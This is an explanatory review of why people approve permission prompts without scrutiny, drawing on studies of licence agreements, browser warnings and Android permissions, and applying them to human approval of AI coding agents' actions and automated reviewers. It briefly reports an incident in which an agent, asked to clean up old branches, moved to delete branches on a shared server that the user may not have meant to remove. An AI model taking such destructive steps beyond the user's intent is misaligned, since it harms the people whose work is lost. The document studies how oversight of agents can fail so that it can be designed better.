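# Click-through consent and permission-prompt fatigue as evidence about human approval of AI actions

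## What an approval prompt asks of a person, and how approval is measured

An approval prompt is a dialog that stops a process until a person allows or refuses the next step. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. They show approval prompts before steps that could do damage, so that a person makes the final decision. How much control this gives them depends on what people do when a dialog interrupts them. Researchers studied this long before AI agents existed, mostly in click-through consent, where a person agrees by pressing a button whether or not they have read the text, and in security warnings, which people can also dismiss with a click.

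### Five dialogs

Someone who opens an account with an online shop ticks a box to accept the terms of service, a contract that usually sits behind a link. Anyone who refuses can't open the account. A first-time visitor to a news site sees a cookie banner with a request to accept tracking, and refusing often takes no more than an extra click or two.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes how Android handled app permissions at the time. A person installing an app saw a list of the phone resources it would have access to, such as the ability to send text messages, and could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. The list appeared only during installation. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) gives the example of a security warning in Firefox, which refuses to load a suspected phishing page (a fake site that collects passwords)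 unless the user clicks a link to override the block.

The newest of the five is an AI agent's request to act. For example, a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. Partway through, the agent stops and asks permission to run `npm test`, which starts the project's automated tests.

A company writes its cookie banner in advance and shows the same one to everybody, whereas an agent chooses its command during the task, so the person who answers may be the first to see that request. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They point out that the person has to judge both what the command would do and whether it belongs to the task they handed over.

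### From proposal to permission

A coding agent consists of a language model that proposes actions and ordinary software that carries them out. The model writes out an action, such as a command with its arguments, and the software checks that text against a list of rules before running it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Many commands that only read files run without approval. When an action needs approval and no rule settles the matter, the software holds the action and shows the user a prompt. The model cannot release the held action, because instructions to the model can change what it attempts but not what the software's rules allow.

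The prompt for the test command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a question about whether to proceed. The person can allow the command once, or allow it and save a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions. Here the class is `npm test` with any arguments, in that project, in this session and later ones. Some prompts also let the person approve the command and pass later decisions to an automated reviewer, a second model that screens the agent's actions in the person's place. The person can also refuse. If they type a reason, the software sends it to the model and the agent continues. A refusal without a reason normally stops the agent's turn.

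Products differ in how much an "always" approval covers. GitHub warns users of Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, about approving a tool for the rest of a session. A user who does this when the agent asks to run `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file, also approves `rm -rf ./*`, which empties the folder. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes narrower approvals for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The default button allows one use, and a menu offers wider approvals for a command prefix, a single web host or a folder. In both products, a person who chooses a wider option approves commands they have not yet seen.

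A setting determines whether a person sees a prompt at all. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* uses the term "approval policy" for the setting that controls when its agent Codex must stop and ask. Visual Studio Code still asks by default, but Anthropic's Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where the automated reviewer decides. The routine prompt about `npm test` appears when the user switches to Manual mode or has written a rule that requires it.

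In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Some systems turn to the user after software has detected a breach of policy. Others request approval for a whole kind of action and leave the user to spot the one that should not go ahead. Four of the five commercial agents relied on the user in this way at least some of the time. This difference affects how the older research applies to agents. A phishing warning appears because software has already flagged the page. The prompt about `npm test` appears because a shell command needs approval and no rule covers it, whether or not the command is dangerous. Most such prompts will concern harmless, routine actions.

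### Noticed, understood, wanted

A recorded "yes" shows that somebody pressed a button. The person may also have noticed the request, understood it, or wanted its consequences, but each of these needs its own evidence.

In Cranor's account, a message first has to catch a person's attention and hold it long enough for them to take it in. The person then has to understand the message and, as a separate step, know what to do about it, since someone can understand that a warning signals danger without knowing how to avoid it. Felt and colleagues used a similar sequence to study Android permissions, with an internet survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow, although 24% of the laboratory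 participants showed a competent if imperfect grasp. The questions were exacting, and one tested whether people knew that an app with permission to read calendar entries may not edit them. The researchers themselves discovered only later that every app could view the photo library without any permission, which changed the correct answer to their camera question.

A person can understand an action and approve it without wanting its consequences. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they expected. In a case that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names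 and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A person could read that command carefully, know what deletion does, and still agree to a loss they did not want, because the command does not show whose work the pattern matches.

The information a person needs to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as the problem that agents add to the familiar ones of consent dialogs. For example, uploading a file can be routine or disastrous depending on what the agent copied into it earlier. Inspecting the finished work does not always help either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, note that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code the agent delivers.

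### Four measures and a worked example

The approval rate is the share of all prompts that people accept. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that they refuse. A false refusal occurs when someone refuses a request that was harmless and wanted. Prevalence is the share of requests that are harmful. Anthropic describes its automated reviewer by its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through (one minus the catch rate), and its false-positive rate, which is the share of benign actions that it blocks.

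An ordinary usage log gives only the approval rate. The other measures require knowing which requests were harmful, either by planting harmful ones or by grading real ones afterwards. A refusal in a log is also ambiguous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. If such a request is harmless, refusing it is neither a catch nor a false refusal.

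Suppose a programmer answers 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful and the other 990 are harmless and wanted. A careful reviewer refuses 8 of the harmful requests and mistakenly refuses 2% of the harmless ones, or about 20. That makes about 28 refusals and an approval rate of about 97%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 28 prompts at random has the same approval rate, but each harmful request has only a 2.8% chance of being refused. This person catches 0.28 harmful requests on average, and about three times in four catches none.

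| Person answering 1,000 prompts | Harmful requests refused, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 8 | 19.8 | 97.2% |
| Refuses 28 at random (average) | 0.28 | 27.7 | 97.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |

A person who made no mistakes would approve more than the careful reviewer does, so a rising approval rate can come from better judgement as well as from worse. The general relation shows why. Write p for prevalence, C for the catch rate and F for the share of harmless requests that a person refuses. Then

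approval rate = 1 − pC − (1 − p)F.

When p is 1%, moving C from catching nothing to catching everything changes the approval rate by only one percentage point. Any other variation comes from false refusals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and infers that many of them click reflexively. They may well do so, but the figure is equally consistent with careful review. Anthropic's accompanying test, in which paid testers encountered a planted dangerous command, provides better evidence.

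The approval rate becomes informative when harmful requests are common. A person cannot refuse more harmful requests than they refuse in total, so the share of harmful requests they catch is at most (1 − approval rate) / p, where p is the share of all requests that are harmful. If 10% of requests were harmful, someone who approved 97% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. If only 1% were harmful, the formula would set no limit, because the 3% of requests they refused could include every harmful one.

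Standing rules also make approval rates harder to compare between products or periods, because they change which requests reach the person. If the programmer in the example saves a rule covering 500 of the harmless requests, the careful reviewer then sees 500 prompts and refuses 8 harmful and about 10 harmless ones. The approval rate drops to 96.4%, although the reviewer is as careful as before.

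Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics for tasks in which people must pick out rare events from noise, combines the catch rate and the false refusals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight: the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for people who check AI-assisted work. Sensitivity, written d′, is

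d′ = Φ⁻¹(C) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the careful reviewer, with C at 80% and F at 2%, d′ comes to 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. For the person who refuses at random, C and F are equal on average and d′ is zero. The two people whom the approval rate could not tell apart are now far from each other.

Catch rate alone would mislead in the other direction, because it rewards indiscriminate suspicion. Somebody who refuses every request catches every harmful one but gets no work out of the agent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that accept or reject recommendations, reports rejection rates of 99% for faulty recommendations and 58% for correct ones. Together, those rates would give a d′ of about 2.1, lower than the careful reviewer's despite the higher catch rate. The study also records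 whether a rejection named the criterion that the recommendation had violated. The same check would be worth making with people, since someone might refuse a dangerous command for an unrelated reason, such as that it looked slow.

A low d′ does not establish that the person was careless, because the prompt may have left out a fact they needed and had no other way to check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes the availability of cues from the overseer's ability to notice them. Two questions about human approval of agents' actions remain. The first is how much research on terms of service, cookie banners, app permissions and warnings can predict about it, when the agent's request may be new each time and may lack the information needed to decide. The second is which ways of asking have kept approval deliberate, so that people refuse the harmful requests without also refusing the work they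 wanted done.

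## Why people approve without reading, according to theory

Researchers have offered four explanations for why people approve requests they have not read. Reading may take more effort than its benefits justify. People may respond less to a dialog the more often they see it. Harmful requests may be so rare that people need overwhelming evidence before they refuse one. Or the prompt may arrive while they are busy with something else. All four can apply to the same click, and an approval log doesn't show which ones did. But they imply different remedies, some of which work against each other.

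### Reading can cost more than it saves

People who ignore security warnings have a reputation for laziness. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that they are mostly right to ignore them, because following the advice would take more time than the attacks do. Herley's test is that advice does more good than harm only if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. For a single approval prompt, the same test says to read when

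p × d × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the request is harmful, d is the chance that reading it would reveal the harm, and L is the loss that refusing it would avoid. The verification cost, c, is the time and effort needed to read the request and check whether it is safe.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a person who reads the requests catches half of the harmful ones. Suppose also that reading a request takes about 50 seconds, which costs $0.20 at the $14.50 an hour that Herley uses. If a harmful request would cause a $200 loss, reading is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $200 = $0.10, so the person does better to approve without reading. If the loss would be $20,000, reading is worth $10, fifty times its cost. Reading breaks even at a loss of $400.

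When a prompt shows nothing that separates a harmful request from a harmless one, d is near zero and reading is never worthwhile, however large the loss. The branch-deletion command in Anthropic's incident comes close, because it does not show whose work would be deleted. The person could investigate further, but that would raise both d and c. If spending $2 of time instead of $0.20 raised d from 0.5 to 0.9, the extra effort would be worthwhile only for losses above $4,500.

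The rule also assumes that people know roughly what is at stake before they read. Suppose that 99 of every 100 harmful requests would cost $200 and the other one $20,000, and that all requests look alike until someone reads them. The average loss from a harmful request is then $398, so reading a request is worth $0.199, just under its cost. A person who followed the rule would read nothing and approve the $20,000 request along with the rest. If the prompt showed the size of the possible loss, the same person would read the few requests where it was large.

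Herley's own figures are for phishing, which at the time caught about 0.37% of US internet users a year. If each victim spent ten hours clearing up, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year to phishing, so advice that eliminated it would save each user at most 0.36 seconds a day. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take 164 times as much time as it could save. Herley also found no evidence that certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a site's identity, had ever saved a user from harm. He argues that users respond to the average harm rather than the worst case that security experts describe.

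*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) gives the best-known estimate of reading costs. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The average American internet user visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. McDonald and Cranor valued this time at $3,534 a person and $781 billion for the country. They counted an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it, so reading a policy at home costs only about $0.75, and the third of sites people visited at work account for about four-fifths of the total cost.

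These estimates of c show that nobody could reasonably read every policy, but whether a particular policy is worth ten minutes depends on p, d and L, which the study does not estimate. McDonald and Cranor note that someone who worries only about credit card theft could skip the policies of sites that never ask for a card number.

Herley's argument depends on estimates of harm that are often missing, and Herley concedes that nobody knows how often most attacks succeed. Averages also obscure the fact that a person who could not absorb a $20,000 loss might sensibly spend more than $10 worth of time to avoid a small chance of it. L also depends on who pays. In Herley's examples, banks reimbursed nearly all fraud losses, which left customers with even less reason to be careful. By the same logic, an employee who would bear $200 of a $20,000 loss has no financial reason to read prompts that the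 employer wants them to read.

Herley also takes people's rejection of security advice as a sign that they have weighed it well, but people who had misjudged the risk would reject it too. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, tested this weighing directly by inviting 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. The researchers told each participant the chance that a simulated hack would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much they could reduce that risk with two-factor authentication, which requires an extra code at each login. Participants then chose whether to switch on two-factor authentication.

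Slightly more than half made the choice that was worth more to them after accounting for the time spent on logins. Choosing at random between two options would get half right, so that figure alone is weak evidence of rational choice. Stronger evidence is that decisions improved with the stakes. At medium risk, 58% chose well in the first round and 69% in the second, and participants facing the lowest risk did far worse than those facing the highest. Participants also tended to repeat their first choice, and this earlier behaviour explained more of the variation than the stated risk did. Redmiles and colleagues conclude that people weigh costs and risks, but imperfectly. The experimenters had told participants the equivalents of p and d, which someone answering an agent's prompt is not told.

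The rule treats each prompt separately, although reading one leaves less attention for the next. Herley compares advice-givers to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because each new demand may be reasonable but together they exceed what anyone can give. Böhme and Grossklags, whose theoretical work Redmiles and colleagues summarise, also treat attention as a scarce public good. They recommend limiting the number of requests as well as improving their design.

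### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it repeatedly without consequence. It is involuntary, so a programmer who knows that permission prompts deserve attention may still take in less of the fortieth than of the first.

Thompson and Spencer published the classic description of habituation in 1966, and Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises it. The response to a repeated stimulus usually falls along a negative exponential curve, so each repetition removes a fixed share of what is left and most of the decline comes early. If every dialog removed a fifth of the remaining response, about a third would remain after five dialogs and a tenth after ten. Rapid repetition makes the decline faster or deeper, and people habituate sooner to weak stimuli than to strong ones.

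When the stimulus stops for a while, the response tends to recover, but with repeated rounds of exposure and rest it fades faster each time. If approval prompts follow this pattern, a programmer's attention would partly recover over a weekend away, then fade sooner the following week than it did the week before.

Habituation can also spread from one stimulus to others that resemble it, which psychologists call generalization. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and complied with it less. The effect depended on how similar the two looked and felt, and the researchers attribute it to generalization rather than fatigue. Fatigue would weaken the response to any dialog, while habituation should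 largely leave the response to a different-looking one unchanged. A 2025 journal article with the same main title reports three experiments in which a different appearance or a different way of responding limited generalization.

This matters for AI agents because harmful and harmless requests usually arrive in the same dialog. A person may never have seen a particular dangerous command, but they have seen the dialog's frame and buttons hundreds of times. "Approval fatigue" is a broader term for any decline in scrutiny as prompts accumulate, whether it comes from habituation, ordinary tiredness or the reasonable conclusion that reading isn't worth the effort.

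Habituation is hard to distinguish from that reasonable conclusion. Herley cites research by Sunshine and colleagues, who found that people effectively learn to ignore certificate warnings by seeing them repeatedly when there is no real threat. Habituation would produce this result, but so would a sensible person's falling estimate of p. A week without prompts could help tell the two apart, because it should revive a habituated person's attention but give no new reason to read to someone who had calculated that reading was a waste of time. Credible news of an attack should make the calculating person start reading again at once, and the habituated person less reliably. Single-session experiments cannot show whether attention recovers after a break, and *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) criticises earlier studies for measuring a process that develops over time at only one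 point. Brain imaging provides another measure because it records a response to the warning before any click.

Habituation would explain why people barely look at a dialog, but not why they then press "allow" rather than refuse. They press "allow" because it lets the work continue, or because it has nearly always been the right answer.

### When harm is rare

According to signal detection theory, each request seems dangerous to some degree, and a person refuses when the apparent danger exceeds some threshold. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average, but a routine deletion can look alarming and a disastrous upload can look ordinary. Two people can be equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as measured by the theory's d′, and still have very different catch rates if one refuses on a slight suspicion and the other waits until they are almost certain.

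The best threshold depends on how common harm is and on what each mistake costs. Call a harmful request that somebody approves a miss. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a person should refuse when the evidence is more probable for a harmful request than for a harmless one by a factor greater than

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss).

If the two mistakes are equally bad and half of all requests are harmful, the threshold is 1, and the person should refuse whenever the evidence points even slightly towards harm. If 1% are harmful, the threshold is 99, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Evidence that is 50 times as probable for a harmful request as for a harmless one would not justify a refusal, since a request with that evidence would still be harmless about two times in three.

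When harmful requests are rare, a reviewer using the best threshold catches a much smaller share of them. The careful reviewer in the earlier example had a d′ of about 2.9. Suppose that missing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are equally bad. If half of all requests are harmful, this reviewer should catch 93% of the harmful ones and refuse 7% of the harmless ones. If only 1% are harmful, the same reviewer, with the same d′, should catch only 45% of the harmful ones and refuse about 0.1% of the harmless ones.

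It is unrealistic to assume that a miss and a false refusal do equal harm when an agent can delete a database. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false refusal, the threshold at 1% prevalence drops back to 1. The careful reviewer's catch rate of 80% with 2% false refusals would be the best available if a miss did about 17 times as much harm. A reviewer who can still recognise danger may therefore have a low catch rate because they misjudge how harmful each error is, or because they judge it accurately but the harm falls on somebody else.

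In visual search experiments, people move their thresholds in this direction. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often a target appeared in the images people searched. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. It also appears in simulated baggage screening, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and transport security officers are susceptible too.

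*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. The researchers also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria.

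Most of those experiments used a prevalence of 2–5%, and harmful requests from an agent may well be rarer than that. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), by Mitroff and Biggs, examined a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Because detection varied with how often each kind of item appeared, someone who reliably notices risky deletions might still overlook an unusual kind of data leak.

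The prevalence effect seems to depend partly on feedback. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because this taught them how rare targets were. Some experiments without feedback found little or no prevalence effect. In certain classification tasks it reversed, and people counted more things as targets as real ones became scarce. Users of AI agents get unreliable feedback, because a command that silently exposes a password may appear to work as well as a harmless one. If people learn from these outcomes as they do from feedback in the laboratory, they will come to think harm is even rarer than it is.

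Visual search is an imperfect comparison because a weapon in a baggage image is usually visible to a careful searcher, while the fact that makes a command dangerous may not appear in the prompt at all. Some misses in the laboratory may also have little to do with a threshold for evidence. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people sometimes get so used to answering "absent" that they do so too soon. A chance to take back an answer would help with such mistakes. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which people also have a quitting threshold, the time they will search before giving up. The equivalent for a prompt would be the time a person spends reading before approving, which the reading rule also predicts should shrink as p falls.

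Attempts to counter the effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several measures, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

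### Interruption

People are usually doing something else when a prompt appears. *More Harm Than Good* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examines how this affects their response. Psychologists have two main accounts of why people perform worse when two tasks overlap. In the capacity-sharing account, both tasks draw on one limited supply of mental resources, so each gets less. In the bottleneck account, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done worse.

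In their laboratory experiment, 24 people learned which app permissions were malicious and had to pass a quiz on them before answering permission warnings. They went against their training 22.9% of the time when a warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, 8.8% when it appeared just after they had recalled the code, and 7.4% when they had no code to remember. The last two rates did not differ significantly.

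This result is hard to explain in other ways, because participants had learned beforehand which permissions to reject and saw the same number of warnings in every condition. The difference came from the timing of the warnings. Each warning listed only the permissions the app requested, so people had to recall from their training which ones were malicious. The researchers concluded that holding the code in memory interfered with that recall. However, a single error rate does not show whether the memory task made people worse at recognising malicious permissions or more willing to accept them.

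A second experiment used a real message from the Chrome browser, which offered to remove unwanted software. With advice from Google engineers, Jenkins and colleagues chose five moments when users were likely to be free and four when they were likely to be busy, and showed the message to 856 online workers. At the free moments, 22% to 46% ignored it, with the lowest rate among people waiting for a page to load. At the busy moments, such as halfway through typing a sentence, 74% to 87% ignored it. These percentages measure attention rather than judgement, because any click counted as a response, including one on "Dismiss".

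The Chrome message let people carry on with their task, but an ignored approval prompt leaves the agent idle, so approving is the quickest way for people to get back to their own work. There is also some evidence that interruption increases acceptance. *Press accept to update now* found that people were more likely to accept fraudulent update messages that interrupted a demanding memory task than those that appeared after it.

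Jenkins and colleagues limit their advice to messages that can wait. An agent's request can wait because the held action does no damage, but the task stalls in the meantime. Interruption should also matter most to people who do other work while the agent runs, since answering prompts is the main task for someone who just watches it.

### Where the predictions and remedies differ

| Explanation | Prediction for repeated approval | What should restore scrutiny | Remedy it implies |
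|---|---|---|---|
| Reading does not pay | People stop reading as they learn that requests are nearly always harmless | Higher stakes, or a prompt that makes the danger quicker to find | Ask only when p × d × L exceeds c, and show the possible loss |
| Habituation | Attention falls fastest over the first few prompts and also falls for similar dialogs | A break, though only in part and for a shorter time after each round | Ask less often, and give important requests a different appearance |
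| Harm is rare | People need stronger evidence to refuse as they learn how rare harm is, while their sensitivity stays the same | More frequent harmful requests, or a higher cost for misses | Remove harmless requests, or plant harmful ones and give feedback |
| Interruption | Mistakes depend on what the person is doing, however many prompts came before | A free moment | Hold requests until a break in the person's work |

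Asking less often is a remedy under the first two explanations, and also under the last, because fewer prompts mean fewer interruptions. Other remedies conflict. A fixed layout makes prompts easier to read because people know where to look for the command and the possible loss, but varying the appearance should reduce habituation. Reserving a distinctive look for dangerous requests would serve both aims, provided that the software can tell which requests are dangerous. Holding requests until a natural break avoids interruption, but the person may then face twelve decisions at once, some about steps whose purpose they no longer remember.

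Planting harmful requests raises their prevalence but gives people more prompts to read. In the example of 1,000 prompts with 10 harmful ones, 40 planted requests would lower the best threshold from 99 to about 20, if missing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are equally bad. A standing rule that allowed 500 of the harmless requests would lower it to 49 and also save reading time. An automated reviewer that blocked nine of the ten harmful requests before anyone saw them would raise the threshold to 990. The agent would be much safer overall, but the person would be less likely to refuse the one harmful request that got through.

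## What usage records show about terms, warnings and app permissions

Records of ordinary use show that people open few contracts, as expected if reading them is rarely worthwhile. For most kinds of browser warning, people heed the warning more often than not, even though repetition was expected to dull their attention and lead them to click past. Their answers to app permission requests fall somewhere between these two patterns.

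### Licence agreements

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They counted how many opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that says what a buyer may do with a program. One or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers did, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen's 2009 working paper, which has the same title and a somewhat smaller sample, describes the method. A research company recruited a panel of American households that let it log every web page they opened and how long they stayed there. The researchers studied the panel's visits to 66 software companies in January 2007. People opened a licence agreement in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or about one visit in 2,200. They spent a median of 29 seconds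 on it, although the average agreement was 2,277 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read. Many visitors had no plans to buy anything, so the researchers also looked at the 3,534 people who began to pay. Of these, 6 had opened the agreement during the month.

This study excluded companies that made customers click "I agree" before paying, so its figures measure how many people looked for a contract they were free to ignore. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* is closer to click-through consent. It covers about 2,500 people who had agreed to share data with a large software company and who saw a licence screen partway through an installation. They spent a median of six seconds on that screen. Assuming that the agreement took at least two minutes to read, MeasuringU estimates that no more than 8% of users read it in full.

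People say they are more careful than the browsing records show. In a survey of 147 students by Becher and Unger-Aviram, cited by Bakos and colleagues, 60% said they skimmed or read parts of a standard contract before agreeing to it. The browsing records do show a tiny response to risk. People opened the agreement in 0.14% of visits to providers of free software, about three times the rate for companies that sold it. They were also more likely to open the agreements of small companies. This fits the reading rule, since shoppers have more reason to suspect a bad term from a little-known company.

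Bakos and colleagues tested an argument against regulating such contracts. According to this argument, if enough customers read the terms and refuse to buy when the terms are bad, sellers will offer good terms to everybody, and the rest can safely agree without reading. The researchers estimated that a year of maintenance and support, a term that buyers value, costs the seller about a fifth of the product's price. A seller with 1,000 customers paying $50 each would spend $10,000 to include it. By leaving it out, the seller would lose at most the one or two customers who read the agreement, or $100 in sales. For the argument to hold, about 20% of customers would have to read the terms, some 200 times as many as did.

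Careful readers can protect others in this way only when everyone receives the same text, which is rarely true of an AI agent's requests.

### Browser warnings

Many security specialists assumed that users ignored warnings as readily as they ignored contracts. Felten and McGraw wrote that, given a choice between security and dancing pigs, "the user will pick dancing pigs every time". Laboratory studies seemed to support this assumption. In a 2009 study by Sunshine and colleagues, participants visited their own bank's website, and 90% continued past the certificate warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, while 55% did so in Firefox 3.

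In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this belief against what people did on their own computers. Firefox and Chrome collect usage statistics from people who agree to share them. In the spring and early summer of 2013, the researchers used these systems to record 25,405,944 warnings and whether the user went on to the site. These were malware warnings (about sites that spread harmful software), phishing warnings, and certificate (SSL) warnings.

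| Warning | Shown in Firefox | Continued in Firefox | Shown in Chrome | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 2,163,866 | 7.2% | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 100,004 | 9.1% | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| Certificate (SSL) | 10,976 | 33.0% | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

The percentages come from each browser's standard release, except the Firefox certificate figure, which comes from a test version with far fewer users. Most people turned back from five of the six warnings. If people always clicked yes, every percentage in the table would be close to 100.

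The malware and phishing figures are unusually informative because nearly every site on the list behind these warnings is dangerous. Prevalence is therefore close to 1, and the approval rate is roughly one minus the catch rate. Firefox users heeded about 93% of malware warnings, and Chrome users about 77%. Chrome's warnings may have been harder to believe because Chrome blocked a whole page if it loaded a single item, such as an advertisement, from a listed address, so people sometimes saw a malware warning about a site they trusted. Firefox removed the item without showing a warning. The share of Chrome users who continued also varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%.

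People usually heeded five of the six types of warning. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which made up two-thirds of all the warnings they saw, so they continued past roughly half of the total. A single combined rate would have hidden most of this difference between types.

Akhawe and Felt give two reasons why their results differ from those of laboratory studies. Browser makers had redesigned their warnings since most of the earlier studies, partly in response to those studies. The laboratory setting also encouraged people to click through. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

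People continued past certificate warnings at a rate 37 percentage points higher in Chrome than in Firefox, partly because of how the browsers counted. Firefox normally stored a decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox records one approval out of two warnings and Chrome nine out of ten, for identical behaviour. Chrome also didn't let people continue past certificate errors on some important sites, including PayPal and Twitter. If nobody would have continued to those sites given the choice, this difference accounts for up to 15 of the 37 points.

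The design of the warnings probably mattered too. Firefox's certificate warning showed a policeman and called the connection "untrusted". Getting past it took three clicks, compared with one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks made the difference. Of the people who made the first two clicks, 84% made the third. Chrome's malware warning also deterred fewer people than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to get past and Firefox's took one. Google had already begun testing redesigns of its certificate warning when the study appeared.

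Chrome users were more likely to continue past some certificate errors than others. They continued 81.8% of the time when the browser did not recognise the organisation that had issued the certificate, but 57.4% of the time when the certificate had expired. Chrome stated the error in the main text of its warning, while Firefox showed it only in a second dialog, where between 78% and 88% of people continued whatever the error. Akhawe and Felt conclude that people use such details when they are easy to see. However, the Chrome and Firefox figures are not quite comparable, because anyone who reached Firefox's second dialog had already clicked twice to get past the warning. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

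Chrome also recorded how long people took to respond to certificate warnings. Of those who continued, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who left to do so. People continued past the most common error most often and fastest, which is equally consistent with habituation and with having learned to expect that the error is harmless.

Even these warnings were rare compared with the prompts an AI agent can produce. Over about five weeks, copies of Chrome that showed any certificate warnings averaged 3.7 of them. The corresponding averages were 2.8 for malware warnings and 1.9 for phishing warnings. An agent that asks before every command can exceed those numbers in a single task.

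Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against a fake login page. Users of an experimental version of Chrome that updates daily continued past 54.8% of malware warnings. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux and pre-release browsers as signs of technical skill but did not check this. The pattern also had exceptions, such as Linux users being the most cautious group when Chrome warned of malware. Still, the results give no reason to assume that programmers will scrutinise a coding agent's requests more closely than other people.

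### App permissions

The evidence on the permission lists that Android used to show at installation comes from a survey and a laboratory study, not from usage records. In the laboratory, though, Felt and colleagues watched 24 people install apps on their own phones. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but did not look, and ten did not know the page had one. Three of those who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps requested permissions, and refusing meant giving up an app the person had just chosen.

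Five of the 25 people interviewed could describe a time when they had decided against an app because of its permissions. In the survey, 56.7% claimed to have done this, but they were not asked for details. Two of the five interviewees understood few or none of the permissions on an app they used, so even a refusal does not show that the person understood the request. Only two of the 25 had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and turned down an app because of them.

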